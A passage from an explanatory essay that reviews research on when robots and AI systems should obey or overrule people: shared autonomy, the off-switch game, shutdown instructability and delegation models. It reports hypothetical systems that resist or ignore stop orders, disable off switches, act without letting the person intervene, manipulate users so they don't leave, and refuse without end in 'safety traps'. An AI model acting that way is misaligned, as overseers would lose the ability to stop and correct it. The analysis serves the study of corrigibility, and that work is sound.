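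Real people also benefited. Seventeen participants landed successfully in 2 per cent of attempts alone and 32 per cent with the copilot, though they still crashed or flew out of bounds in 61 per cent of attempts with it. Fourteen people then used a real robot arm to place a disk on one of two posts. They succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts alone and in all attempts with the copilot, which also cut the number of steps by about a third. They rated the assisted arm higher on every quality except responsiveness. Yoneda and colleagues suspect that people felt disregarded when the copilot strongly corrected a bad command.

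### Does being obeyed matter in itself?

If people dislike being overruled even when the result is good, success rates alone can't identify the best setting. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) measured both performance and the feeling of control. Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to an object, while the system blended each person's direction with its own. Each participant tried five values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) without being told which was in use. After each, they rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm".

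As α rose, the arm took shorter paths but people's sense of agency fell. The fall was clearest in the middle of the range, as ratings at 0 and 0.25 did not differ significantly, and neither did ratings at 0.75 and 1. The robot already knew which object the person was reaching for, so a misunderstood goal can't explain why people felt less in control. Even with α at 1, they kept some control, since the arm moved only while they were pushing the joystick.

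Across all trials, the correlation between sense of agency and path length was 0.52, so people tended to feel more in control when they took longer routes. But α affected both measures. At α = 1, the robot steered in a straight line to the object, which almost guaranteed a short path. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether people who feel more in control at a given α perform worse. In some trials at high α, people took a nearly optimal path and still rated their agency above neutral.

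Collier and colleagues also measured the degree of disobedience by calculating the angle between the direction a person commanded and the direction the arm moved. Larger angles tended to go with a weaker sense of agency. A robot can measure this angle as it moves, so it could use the angle to detect when a person may be losing the feeling of control.

In the last part of the study, participants set α themselves with a dial. In 54 per cent of 192 trials, the average setting was at or near 0.5. The dial started at 0.5, and in two thirds of all trials nobody touched it during the task, so these settings may not reflect a preference for compromise. Participants who chose an extreme mostly chose the robot. In 20 per cent of trials the average was around 1, and in only 5 per cent it was around 0. So although participants' sense of agency fell with more assistance, they did not generally avoid it.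 Collier and colleagues caution that people with disabilities, the most likely users of such arms, may experience agency differently.

An earlier experiment gives more direct, though weak, evidence that some people will accept a slower robot in return for more control. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), ten people with experience in robotics picked up objects with a robot arm, using two methods of assistance. Blending helped only when the robot's hand was close to an object. Hindsight optimisation helped from the start by moving towards all the likely objects at once. People were significantly faster with hindsight optimisation and used the joystick less. On average, though, they preferred blending, answering 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimisation).

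That preference was not statistically significant, as one might expect with ten people, but the difference in how much control they felt was. One participant agreed that hindsight optimisation was faster but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". People who liked hindsight optimisation tended to let the robot do most of the task and used the joystick only to correct it, while those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot.

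The preference did not hold in the harder task of spearing food, where Javdani and colleagues found that people preferred hindsight optimisation to blending and got the bite they wanted more often with it. The joystick could control only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so steering without help was tedious. People may value control about equally in both tasks but give it up when they get enough in return. The studies also differed in other ways, though, including the type of arm and the participants' experience with robots.

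Economists have measured the value of control by letting people give it up for a chance to earn more money. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) describes an experiment in which two participants had to choose one of many projects. The projects looked identical, but each participant could make a costly effort for a chance to learn what every project paid. One participant, the principal, started with the right to choose, while the other, the agent, could only recommend one. Before either made any effort, the principal could hand the right to choose to the agent, which gave the agent a stronger reason to investigate.

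Principals delegated the decision only about 40 per cent of the time when doing so would have raised their expected earnings. They had reasonable expectations about how hard the agent would work, so pessimism doesn't explain their reluctance. To test whether principals disliked being overruled, Fehr and colleagues compared principals who had delegated and received the same payoff. Some learned which project was best for them and then saw the agent choose another, while others never learned which project was best. Those who had been overruled were less likely to delegate in the next round. Principals also delegated more often in a version of the experiment where no one could overrule them, even though delegating was less profitable there.

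Some of this may be regret, as Fehr and colleagues suggest. A principal who knows the best project and watches the agent pick a different one can see what she would have earned by keeping control. Agents in the experiment also had their own interests, while the robot in Milli and colleagues' model shares the person's, so people might mind less if a robot overruled them for their own benefit. But Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to separate the value of holding a decision right from its practical benefits, and found that a large majority of participants valued the right for its own sake.

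### If control is part of the reward

Suppose the person in the drinks example loses k whenever the robot overrules her, whether or not it brings the right drink. Her net gain from having a robot that sometimes disobeys is then

Δ − k(1 − O) = (1 − O) × (average gain per refusal − k)

The robot should now overrule her only if it expects to gain more than k by doing so. On day 5, it expects to gain 0.97 when all four earlier orders disagree with today's and 0.60 when three do. If k is below 0.60, the inferring robot's policy is still best. If k is between 0.60 and 0.97, the robot should overrule her only when all four disagree. If k is above 0.97, it should always obey. With k at 0.7, for example, the inferring robot's net gain is 0.012 and the threshold robot's is 0.022. So if the person values control, the designer has a reason to use a threshold even when the robot's model is correct.

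Theorem 1 still holds after this change. The best robot does at least as well on average as a literally obedient one, because it can avoid the penalty by always obeying. But Theorem 3, under which literal obedience is best only for a perfectly rational person, no longer holds. If k is above 1, the person would rather have the wrong drink by her own choice than the right one against her orders, so the robot should always obey her, even though she is wrong one time in five. If k is below 1, the robot eventually becomes sure enough to correct all her mistakes, and its net gain approaches 0.2 × (1 − k).

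A fixed k is a simplification, because most people would be glad to have an obvious typing error corrected, and they may care more about steering their own wheelchair than about choosing a drink. Javdani and colleagues had already built into hindsight optimisation a penalty that grew with the square of the distance between the person's command and the robot's action. People still felt less in control than with blending, so a penalty of the right general form may not be enough if its size is wrong.

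The robot also can't learn the size of k from orders alone. In Milli and colleagues' model, the person chooses each order as if the robot will carry it out. Being obeyed would add the same k to the value of every possible order, which leaves the probabilities of her choices unchanged. Someone who cares a great deal about control therefore gives the same orders as someone who doesn't care about it. A designer would need other evidence, such as how people set a dial like the one in Collier and colleagues' study, preferably with no default setting, because most people leave it unchanged.

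Losing control may also change how carefully people give orders. Fehr and colleagues found that between 30 and 50 per cent of participants without the right to decide made no effort, although a little effort would almost always have left them better off. Suppose that, in the drinks example, a person who knew the robot might overrule her became careless, so that only 60 per cent of her orders were right instead of 80 per cent. On day 5, the inferring robot would bring her the right drink 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a literally obedient robot whose owner still took care. The inferring robot would not catch up until day 17.

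## Should an order to stop be treated like any other order?

In Milli and colleagues' model, stopping is just another action, so the inferring robot disobeys an order to stop whenever its estimate of the person's preferences favours carrying on. This is awkward because people mostly want an off switch for when something has gone wrong with the robot, and the fault may be in that estimate.

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to resist a stop order, even without a survival instinct, because it will usually achieve less of that goal if someone switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot that tries to serve a person's preferences would leave its off switch alone.

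### The off-switch game

The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the person. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each value. It has three moves:

- It can act at once, bypassing her. She gets U.
- It can switch itself off. She gets 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead and gets U, or switches the robot off and gets 0.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a perfectly rational person to decide, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 7 on average.

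Waiting for a rational person is never worse than the other two moves, whatever the robot believes. She picks the larger of U and 0 in each case, while a robot deciding alone has to settle for U in every case or 0 in every case:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better than acting if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good gets 9.9 from waiting and 9.8 from acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the principle that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

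The argument works only if the robot treats her decision as evidence about U. If it expects the switch to go off at random half the time, waiting is worth only 2 and it should act at once. The robot must also be trying to serve her, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that getting a robot to do that is a difficult open problem.

### How confidence and human error weaken the incentive

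Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

This is at least 4 only if e is at most 0.3, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. The autonomy advantage of bypassing her is 10e − 3. A robot 90 per cent sure the action is good waits only if e is at most 0.1, and one 97 per cent sure only if e is at most 0.03. The café robot that brought everybody coffee similarly compared how often customers order wrongly with how often its prior is wrong.

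The better a robot knows a person, the less reason it has to let her stop it. Sometimes this is what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't show the toddler an off switch.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) let the person's error rate depend on whether the action is good or bad. If she wrongly stops a share f of good actions and misses a share m of bad ones, waiting is worth 7(1 − f) − 3m in the example, and it beats acting when 7f is less than 3(1 − m). The robot therefore has a reason to bypass her only if she sometimes stops good actions. If she never does but misses half of the bad ones, waiting is still better, because the robot would have taken all the bad actions without her.

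Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a noisily rational person. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules its best guess)

Responsiveness is how fast her probability of allowing the action rises as U rises. The first term is what the robot gains because her decision depends on U, and the second is what it would lose if she pressed the switch at random. When the robot is nearly certain of U, σ² is close to zero and the first term almost disappears.

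A designer who responds by making the robot less sure of itself than the evidence warrants can make it less valuable. Suppose e is 0.4 and the action has a 0.7 chance of being good, but the designer makes the robot believe the chance is 0.5. The robot waits and earns 3, although acting would have earned 4. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. However, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a robot will stay under the supervision of an imperfect person only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants, rather than making a single best prediction of her preferences.

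The game also assumes that the robot can get further information only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot could learn about U another way, it might disable the switch, learn U, and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts this as a third weakness of the result, alongside overconfident robots and irrational people.

### Faults that also remove the reason to stop

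Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the robot's incentive to stop depends on its model being right, while people most need an off switch when the model is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues based their game on CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), a type of assistance game. Carey uses the supervision POMDP of Milli and colleagues, but allows for programming errors in the robot's reward function.

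In one scenario, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the person and a risky one worth 2 to half of people and −50 to the other half. The person knows which half she belongs to. Nine robots in ten have the correct reward function. In the tenth, a programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54.

The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because it calculates that the action is better for both kinds of people. It can still learn from her orders which kind she is, but this doesn't change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and the person is the kind who loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if she always gives the best order, the average is about −1.05. A literally obedient robot would score 1.5 because it never consults its reward function.

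Suppose the person can also order the robot to stop after it has started the risky action but before the harm is done. This doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to comply, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping. If the programmers hard-code the robot to stop when told, she can order the safe action every time and stop any robot that starts the risky one. This yields 1 from working robots and 0 from faulty ones, or 0.9 on average.

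Theorem 1 of Milli and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it requires a correct model of the person. One could reply that a well-designed robot would allow for the possibility of a sign error and take an order to stop as evidence of one. Carey answers that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all the possibilities is intractable. Any shortcuts the programmers took would also have to be free of serious mistakes.

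The trial period that Milli and colleagues propose doesn't solve the problem either. Carey imagines a robot that can't tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one. During the trial, the person keeps ordering the better one. The robot thinks there is only one action, so her orders always match its predictions. It concludes that it predicts her perfectly and starts acting on its own judgement. If the better action is to shut down, the robot will permanently ignore her orders to shut down.

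Hard-coding has its own weakness, because the faulty robot will take a route to its goal on which nobody can give it a stop order, if there is one. Carey considers giving the robot a large reward for stopping, but then robots that work correctly stop as well and the person gets nothing. A reward equal to what the robot would have expected from carrying on makes it roughly indifferent, so a trivial consideration can decide whether it lets itself be stopped. It leaves the switch alone if avoiding it has a slight disadvantage, but avoids being stopped if it could put the switch's parts to some slight use. Carey concludes that designers should aim for a small stop module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the system contains large errors. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove the module.

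### A rational person who can't see everything

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that the best assistant sometimes acts without giving even a perfectly rational person the chance to switch it off.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

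| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. With version 1.0 on her computer, the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. With version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she lets it run. The overall average is 1. This rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 at once and waits only when it has code for version 2.0, even though she makes the same decisions as before. Running the version 1.0 code gains 3 when it suits her computer and loses only 1 when it doesn't.

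If either side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision without loss. Between these extremes, the assistant may wait less when the person knows more or when it knows less itself. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, a person who sees only the first digit does best with an assistant that always waits, and together they earn 1. If she sees the whole number, they can earn up to 4/3, but only if the assistant runs one of its two types of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also give a case in which an assistant with less information waits less.

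Letting the assistant send messages can also make it wait less, if it has too few different messages to describe every situation. Another example from Garber and colleagues has two rare situations, in which a wrong action lowers the payoff a lot, and a common one, in which it lowers the payoff much less. Only the assistant knows which situation it is in. Without messages, its best policy is to wait every time, for an average payoff of 7.5. With two possible messages, it can use them to tell the human which rare situation it is in and act alone in the common one, which earns 9.75. With three, it can describe every situation, so it can always wait and earn 10.25. With these payoffs, an assistant with two messages can also earn 9.75 by always waiting and using one message for two situations, but acting alone in the common situation would be strictly better if one of the payoffs there were slightly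 higher.

The assistant in these examples bypasses the person for her benefit. Garber and colleagues still see a reason for concern, because a model's payoffs may not capture everything she cares about.

### Making a stop order binding

Instead of hoping that a robot will find a reason to stop, designers could require it to. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a property called *shutdown instructability*, which has three parts:

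1. Obedience: the system shuts down whenever the person tells it to.
2. Vigilance: the system ensures that she asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she would expect carrying on to be worse.
3. Caution: shutting down would never leave her below a neutral level of value, on average.

Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could break the first condition by opening a new window after the user closes the old one, and the second by steering the conversation so that she doesn't want to leave. The third condition prohibits a system from making itself so indispensable that nobody dares to switch it off.

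Carey and Everitt prove that a system with all three properties has an expected value of at least zero. This guarantee is modest, because a person who stops every action counts as vigilant, and in the numerical example she gets 0 when a robot acting alone would get her 4. The guarantee also requires her to supervise the system constantly and never miss an action she has reason to stop. A noisily rational person always has some chance of missing one, so no imperfect person in the model of Milli and colleagues is vigilant.

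In return, the system's mistakes about the person do her less harm. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, there are two kinds of people, who respond differently when a system manipulates what they say they want. A system that maximises its estimate of a person's preferences manipulates her, then corrects for the distortion it expects. It scores more than 2/3 if it is right about which kind of person she is, but −2/3 if it is wrong. A system that does as she says without manipulating her scores 2/3 with either kind.

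Vigilance and caution are hard to program because they depend on what the person really values. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that if designers knew that, they could build a system that pursued it directly and would have much less need for a stop order. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of her, or penalising actions with large or irreversible effects.

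Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids putting the person's full preferences into the safety requirements. The system has five objectives, in this order of priority:

1. Wait for the person's approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

Each objective has a weight, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that success at the task can never make up for failing to wait. If task values lie between −B and B, the first weight must exceed the sum of the third weight, half the fourth, and B times the fifth. Nayebi proves that in a single round the best system under these weights always waits, however unreliable the person is and whatever each side can see.

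In the numerical example, always waiting earns 7 − 10e, where e is the probability that she errs. This is 1 less than acting if she errs 40 per cent of the time, and negative if she errs more than 70 per cent of the time. In the file-deletion game, always waiting earns 1 instead of 1.75 if the assistant can't send messages, but 2 if it can tell her which code it has. Nayebi shows that a system can meet the formal requirements for accepting correction and still do the person more harm than good. To guarantee a value of at least zero, he has to assume vigilance and caution, as Carey and Everitt do.

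Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to systems that have learned their objectives imperfectly, but the extended guarantee is much weaker. It requires certain safety margins to exceed a term for future rewards. One of these margins is at most the fourth weight, while the term is more than eight times that weight multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the value of a reward next round relative to one now. So γ has to be below 1/9, which would make the system extremely short-sighted. The bound on the probability of failure then grows more than ninefold with each extra round. The design might still work over long tasks, but the proof gives little reason to expect it.

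Benavoli and colleagues also rank objectives, but give absolute priority only to the person's instruction about shutting down, so no expected gain can justify ignoring a stop order. A finite penalty for ignoring one would fail whenever the robot expected to gain more than the penalty by carrying on. Carey's faulty robot, which expects up to 54 from carrying on, would do so despite a penalty of 50.

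### What a wrong stop costs

Nayebi's system asks permission before every action, but another robot could act without asking and be required to obey only orders to stop. It would lose the autonomy advantage only on those orders, and could still correct the person's choice of drinks or trains.

Whether this rule is worthwhile depends on how often robots are faulty. Suppose the person errs 40 per cent of the time, so that a working robot's expected value is 3 if it respects her decision and 4 if it ignores it. A faulty robot is just as confident, but its action is worth −50. Respecting her decision reduces its expected loss from 50 to 20. The rule therefore lowers expected value by 1 with a working robot and raises it by 30 with a faulty one, so it is beneficial on average if more than one robot in 31 is faulty.

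The case for obeying is stronger if a wrong stop does little harm. In the examples so far, a person who wrongly stops the robot loses the whole value of a good action. But often she can restart the robot and lose only some time. In other cases, stopping is harmful. The table shows how these differences change the original example, with a working robot.

| Effect of stopping | Value of respecting her decision | Better than ignoring it if e is below |
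|---|---|---|
| A good action is lost | 7 − 10e | 0.30 |
| A good action is delayed, at a cost of 1 | 7 − 3.7e | 0.81 |
| A good action is lost, and every stop does 5 of damage | 5.5 − 12e | 0.125 |

Even a working robot should obey an order to stop from a person who is wrong most of the time, if she can easily undo a wrong stop. When stopping is dangerous, she has to be much more reliable before the robot should obey. A car that brakes to a halt in the fast lane may cause the accident its passenger feared. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that runs an electricity network.

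Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right response to a shutdown request depends on the circumstances, and that existing technical solutions reduce performance a good deal. He therefore defines the problem as getting systems to shut down in specified circumstances, and concentrates on those where carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe. This narrower requirement should reduce performance less in ordinary use. But if the system itself has to judge whether the circumstances apply, a fault in its model can again lead it to ignore the order, as with Carey's faulty robot, which would have judged that everything was fine.

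Designers can deal with many dangerous stops without giving the system this discretion, by deciding in advance what stopping involves. A car can respond to a stop order by pulling over at the first safe place, and Carey and Everitt suggest that a system should ideally shut down by ending its influence on the world and responsibly handing back control. The car must still stop, but it has some freedom in how it does so. Restricting who can give the order is a better way to handle the toddler. If only her parents can stop the car remotely, it still has to obey them but never has to decide whether to ignore her.

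## What if the system knows more than the person, or wants something different?

In Milli and colleagues' model, the person knows as much about each action as the robot does, and both want the same outcome, so the best robot always obeys a perfectly rational person. But a rational person can still give a bad order if she lacks information the robot has. A blind person who doesn't know a car is coming may tell her guide dog to step into the road. Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse such orders, and they call this intelligent disobedience.

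### The guide dog's game

Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model this situation formally in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*. The person proposes an action, and the robot either obeys or refuses. If it refuses, nothing changes and she can propose another action. Some actions reach her goal, some harm her and some do neither. She can tell which actions reach the goal, but she can't tell the harmful ones from those that do neither. The robot can tell all three kinds apart. The game ends when she reaches her goal or comes to harm.

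| Proposed action | If the robot obeys | If the robot refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | Person +1, robot 0 | Person 0, robot −1 |
| Harms the person | Person −1, robot −1 | Person 0, robot +1 |
| Does neither | Person 0, robot 0 | Person 0, robot −1 |

In a one-step game, the robot should refuse harmful actions and obey all others. If the person has an action that reaches the goal, she should propose it. Otherwise, she can propose anything, because the robot will block whatever would hurt her.

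Suppose she has to take three steps before the goal comes within reach. At each step she has four possible actions. One is harmful, the other three move her forward, and she picks at random. With a literally obedient robot, she gets through all three steps unharmed only 42 per cent of the time, and her average payoff is −0.16. With a robot that refuses harmful actions, she always reaches the goal, so the autonomy advantage Δ is 1.16. Because of the refusals, she makes one extra proposal on average.

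Hornig and Mirsky point out that the robot gets no reward for reaching the goal, so it only has to recognise danger and doesn't need to know where she is going. This avoids many of the problems of an inferring robot, which has to learn what she wants. This approach works only if the designer can specify what counts as harm, which is easier for traffic than for most things.

### Safe but stuck

Suppose the handler is standing on a traffic island and the traffic never stops. Every step off the island is dangerous, so her guide dog keeps her safe by refusing to cross, but she never gets home. Hornig and Mirsky call this a *safety trap*, a set of situations in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the set.

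With the payoffs in the table, the robot can earn unlimited points in a trap, because it gains a point whenever it refuses a harmful order and the model doesn't discount later rewards. Reaching the goal earns it nothing. It may therefore refuse a safe step towards the goal, losing one point, because she might then take a different safe step into a trap.

Hornig and Mirsky reply that if the person has an action that reaches the goal, she can keep proposing it. The robot loses a point each time it refuses, and she can then repeat the order, so the robot does better to obey. They reason backwards from the goal and conclude that the two will always reach it in finite time if a safe route exists.

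I am less sure about the earlier steps, where she can't tell which actions are harmful. If three of her four actions are harmful and she picks at random, a robot that refuses everything gains three points for every one it loses, for as long as she keeps trying. A designer could remove this incentive by giving the robot nothing for refusing a harmful order while still deducting a point for obeying one. The robot would then gain no more from a trap than from the goal, but it would still have no reason to help her out of the trap.

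The model also assumes that the surroundings don't change. On a real street, a guide dog can refuse to cross and then obey the same order a minute later, when the road is clear. Hornig and Mirsky warn that a faulty robot might let a harmful action through. The opposite fault could create a trap where none existed, because a robot that always mistakes a certain shadow for a hole in the pavement will never let its user walk past it.

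### The case for disobedient teammates

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that designers who limit AI systems to strict obedience also limit what those systems can contribute. A good teammate often has abilities that the others lack. Mirsky recommends a procedure, developed with Peter Stone for guide robots, that considers the person's whole plan as well as her latest order:

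1. Keep standing goals in mind, such as the person's safety.
2. Work out what she wants now.
3. Infer how she plans to get it.
4. Check whether the plan conflicts with her aim or the standing goals.
5. If it does, suggest another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the order.

For example, a handler may ask for a turn that is safe but leads to a crossing she can't use safely. A robot that judges one action at a time would make the turn and then refuse at the crossing, while one that has inferred her plan can suggest another route at the turn.

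Mirsky also describes how machines with different amounts of autonomy might disobey. A robotic vacuum cleaner refuses to continue because a small animal is in its path. A surgical robot pauses a surgeon's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding. In both cases the machine may have detected something the person missed. A grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion is harder to defend, because the user has already considered the correction and probably knows more than the checker about what the document should say.

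Mirsky argues that research should begin with systems that fully share their teammates' objectives, that designers should define clearly where a system may act on its own, and that humans should keep ultimate control over the design. Most existing machines that take over from people do so in navigation, where goals and rules are clear and sensors give immediate feedback. Surgery, education and mental health care offer much less clarity and immediate feedback. Mirsky also warns that people could exploit a system's ability to disobey to make it override its own safeguards. When a system overrides a user in a way that seems wrong to them, it can reduce their trust even if the result is good.

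Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine would be less efficient if it examined every command. However, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an AI agent may be reluctant to challenge a request at all, because of sycophancy and a bias towards following instructions.

### Should you ask a biased expert or let him decide?

Economists have long studied a harder case, in which a better-informed subordinate wants something slightly different from what his boss wants. Suppose a house needs repairs costing anything from nothing to £10,000, with every amount equally likely. The builder can see how much it needs, but the owner can't. Call the right amount s, measured in units of £10,000, so s lies between 0 and 1. The owner's loss is the square of the difference between s and what she spends. The builder wants to spend b more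 than the house needs, which is an extra £1,000 if b is 0.1.

If the owner decides alone, with no information, she should spend 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she lets the builder decide, he spends s + b and she always loses b². She therefore does better by letting him decide if b is below about 0.29.

She could also ask the builder how much the house needs and then decide for herself. But if she believed his figure he would inflate it, and if she knocked £1,000 off he would inflate it further. In a 1982 model, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such an expert can credibly report only a range. When b is 0.1, the most the builder can usefully tell her is whether s is above or below 0.3. She then spends the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If s is exactly 0.3, he would like to spend 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he has no reason to misreport whether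 s is above or below 0.3.

The same reasoning shows that each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. When b is 0.1, three ranges would span more than 1.2 in total, so only two fit. The owner's average loss is then (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 0.010 if she lets the builder decide.

| Builder's bias (b) | Owner decides alone | Owner asks, then decides | Builder decides |
|---|---|---|---|
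| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.083 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.123 |

Once b reaches 0.25, the builder can't credibly tell her anything, but until b reaches about 0.29, she still does better by letting him decide than by guessing. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds more generally that a principal does better by delegating than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

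AI advisers may not behave like the builder. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses Crawford and Sobel's ranges as a benchmark for testing advice from language models. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) study an adviser that learns by reinforcement which messages are rewarded. If its aims differ from the listener's, its messages keep changing, but they stay more informative than the standard model predicts. Asking such an adviser might therefore lose less value than the table suggests.

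### Does it help to keep a veto?

Dessein finds that when a principal lets an expert propose a decision, keeping the right to refuse it typically makes the principal worse off, unless their conflict of interest is extreme.

The house shows how this can happen. Suppose b is 0.1, and the owner must either approve the sum the builder proposes or spend nothing. If he always proposed what he wanted, she would refuse anything below 0.2, because the house would need less than 0.1 and spending nothing would be closer. He therefore has a reason to exaggerate. In one equilibrium, he proposes 0.4 whenever the house needs between 0.1 and 0.3. She knows only that it needs 0.2 on average, so 0.4 is no worse for her than spending nothing, and she approves. If the house needs less than 0.1, she spends nothing. If it needs more than 0.3, he proposes what he wants and she approves. Her average loss is 0.016,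 compared with 0.010 if she had let him decide.

In *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, Marino (2007) disputes the general finding with a model in which a veto does better than delegation. An order to stop an AI system is also a kind of veto, and the strongest case for making such orders binding concerned robots with serious faults. A robot with a sign error in its reward function has an extreme conflict of interest with the person, and Dessein's result also favours keeping a veto when the conflict is extreme.

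The right to decide may not give a person much control. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects are good. If the principal finds out, she picks her favourite. If only the agent finds out, she approves his favourite, because choosing blindly would be worse.

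Suppose her favourite project is worth 10 to her and his is worth 8 on average. She finds out with probability 0.5 and he does with probability 0.6. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, she gets

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 8 = 7.4

He effectively makes the decision 30 per cent of the time, although she has the right to overrule him. If she gets busier and finds out only one time in ten, he makes the decision 54 per cent of the time and her payoff falls to about 5.3.

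Giving him formal authority lowers her payoff to 6.8 if neither of them changes how hard they investigate, because he now gets his way when they both know the projects. But he also has more reason to investigate, since she can't overrule him. If his chance of learning about the projects rises to 0.9, her payoff rises to 7.7. An AI system may not need this incentive to investigate, so that argument for delegation could be weaker for AI than for employees.

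The distinction between formal and real authority is easier to apply to AI systems. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies these theories to AI decision support, observes that real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. An AI system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs influences the decision even if a person makes it. If someone approves every plan her assistant suggests because she has no time to check them, the assistant's obedience rate will be 100 per cent even though it is making most of the decisions.

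### When nobody knows how biased the system is

The owner in these examples knows b, as she might after years of working with the same builder. The developers of an AI system can't measure its bias that precisely, and nothing guarantees that the bias is small.

Suppose an AI system replaces the builder, and its bias is 0.1 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The owner's average loss from letting it decide is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, so she would do better to guess. This is true even though the system's average bias is 0.19, well below the 0.29 at which delegation stops being worthwhile. Her loss depends on the average of b², so even a small chance of a large bias adds a lot to it.

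If the owner limits the system's spending to £7,500, her average loss falls to about 0.025. The badly biased version always spends the full amount. The other version reaches the limit only if the house needs more than £6,500, so it can still use its information most of the time.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) studies an AI with an unknown upward bias and finds that a single cap is optimal, so the designer gains nothing by offering different limits to systems that report different biases. It also describes a trade-off in how to build the system, because a method that reduces the average bias may leave the designer less certain about the bias that remains.

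The spending limit affects which system the owner should prefer. Without a limit, she loses 0.040 with a system known to have a bias of 0.2, much less than the 0.109 she loses with the uncertain one. With the best limit for each, she loses about 0.029 with the known system and about 0.025 with the uncertain one. Knowing a system's bias is therefore worth less to her if she can limit its spending.

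To choose the best cap, she needs to know how likely each bias is. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) drops this requirement but assumes she knows the largest possible bias. Rules set for that bias also protect her against all smaller ones. With an AI system, though, she may not know the largest possible bias either.

### When is a misaligned system worth using?

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether to delegate should depend on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and what options are available to it, which the paper calls its *reach*.

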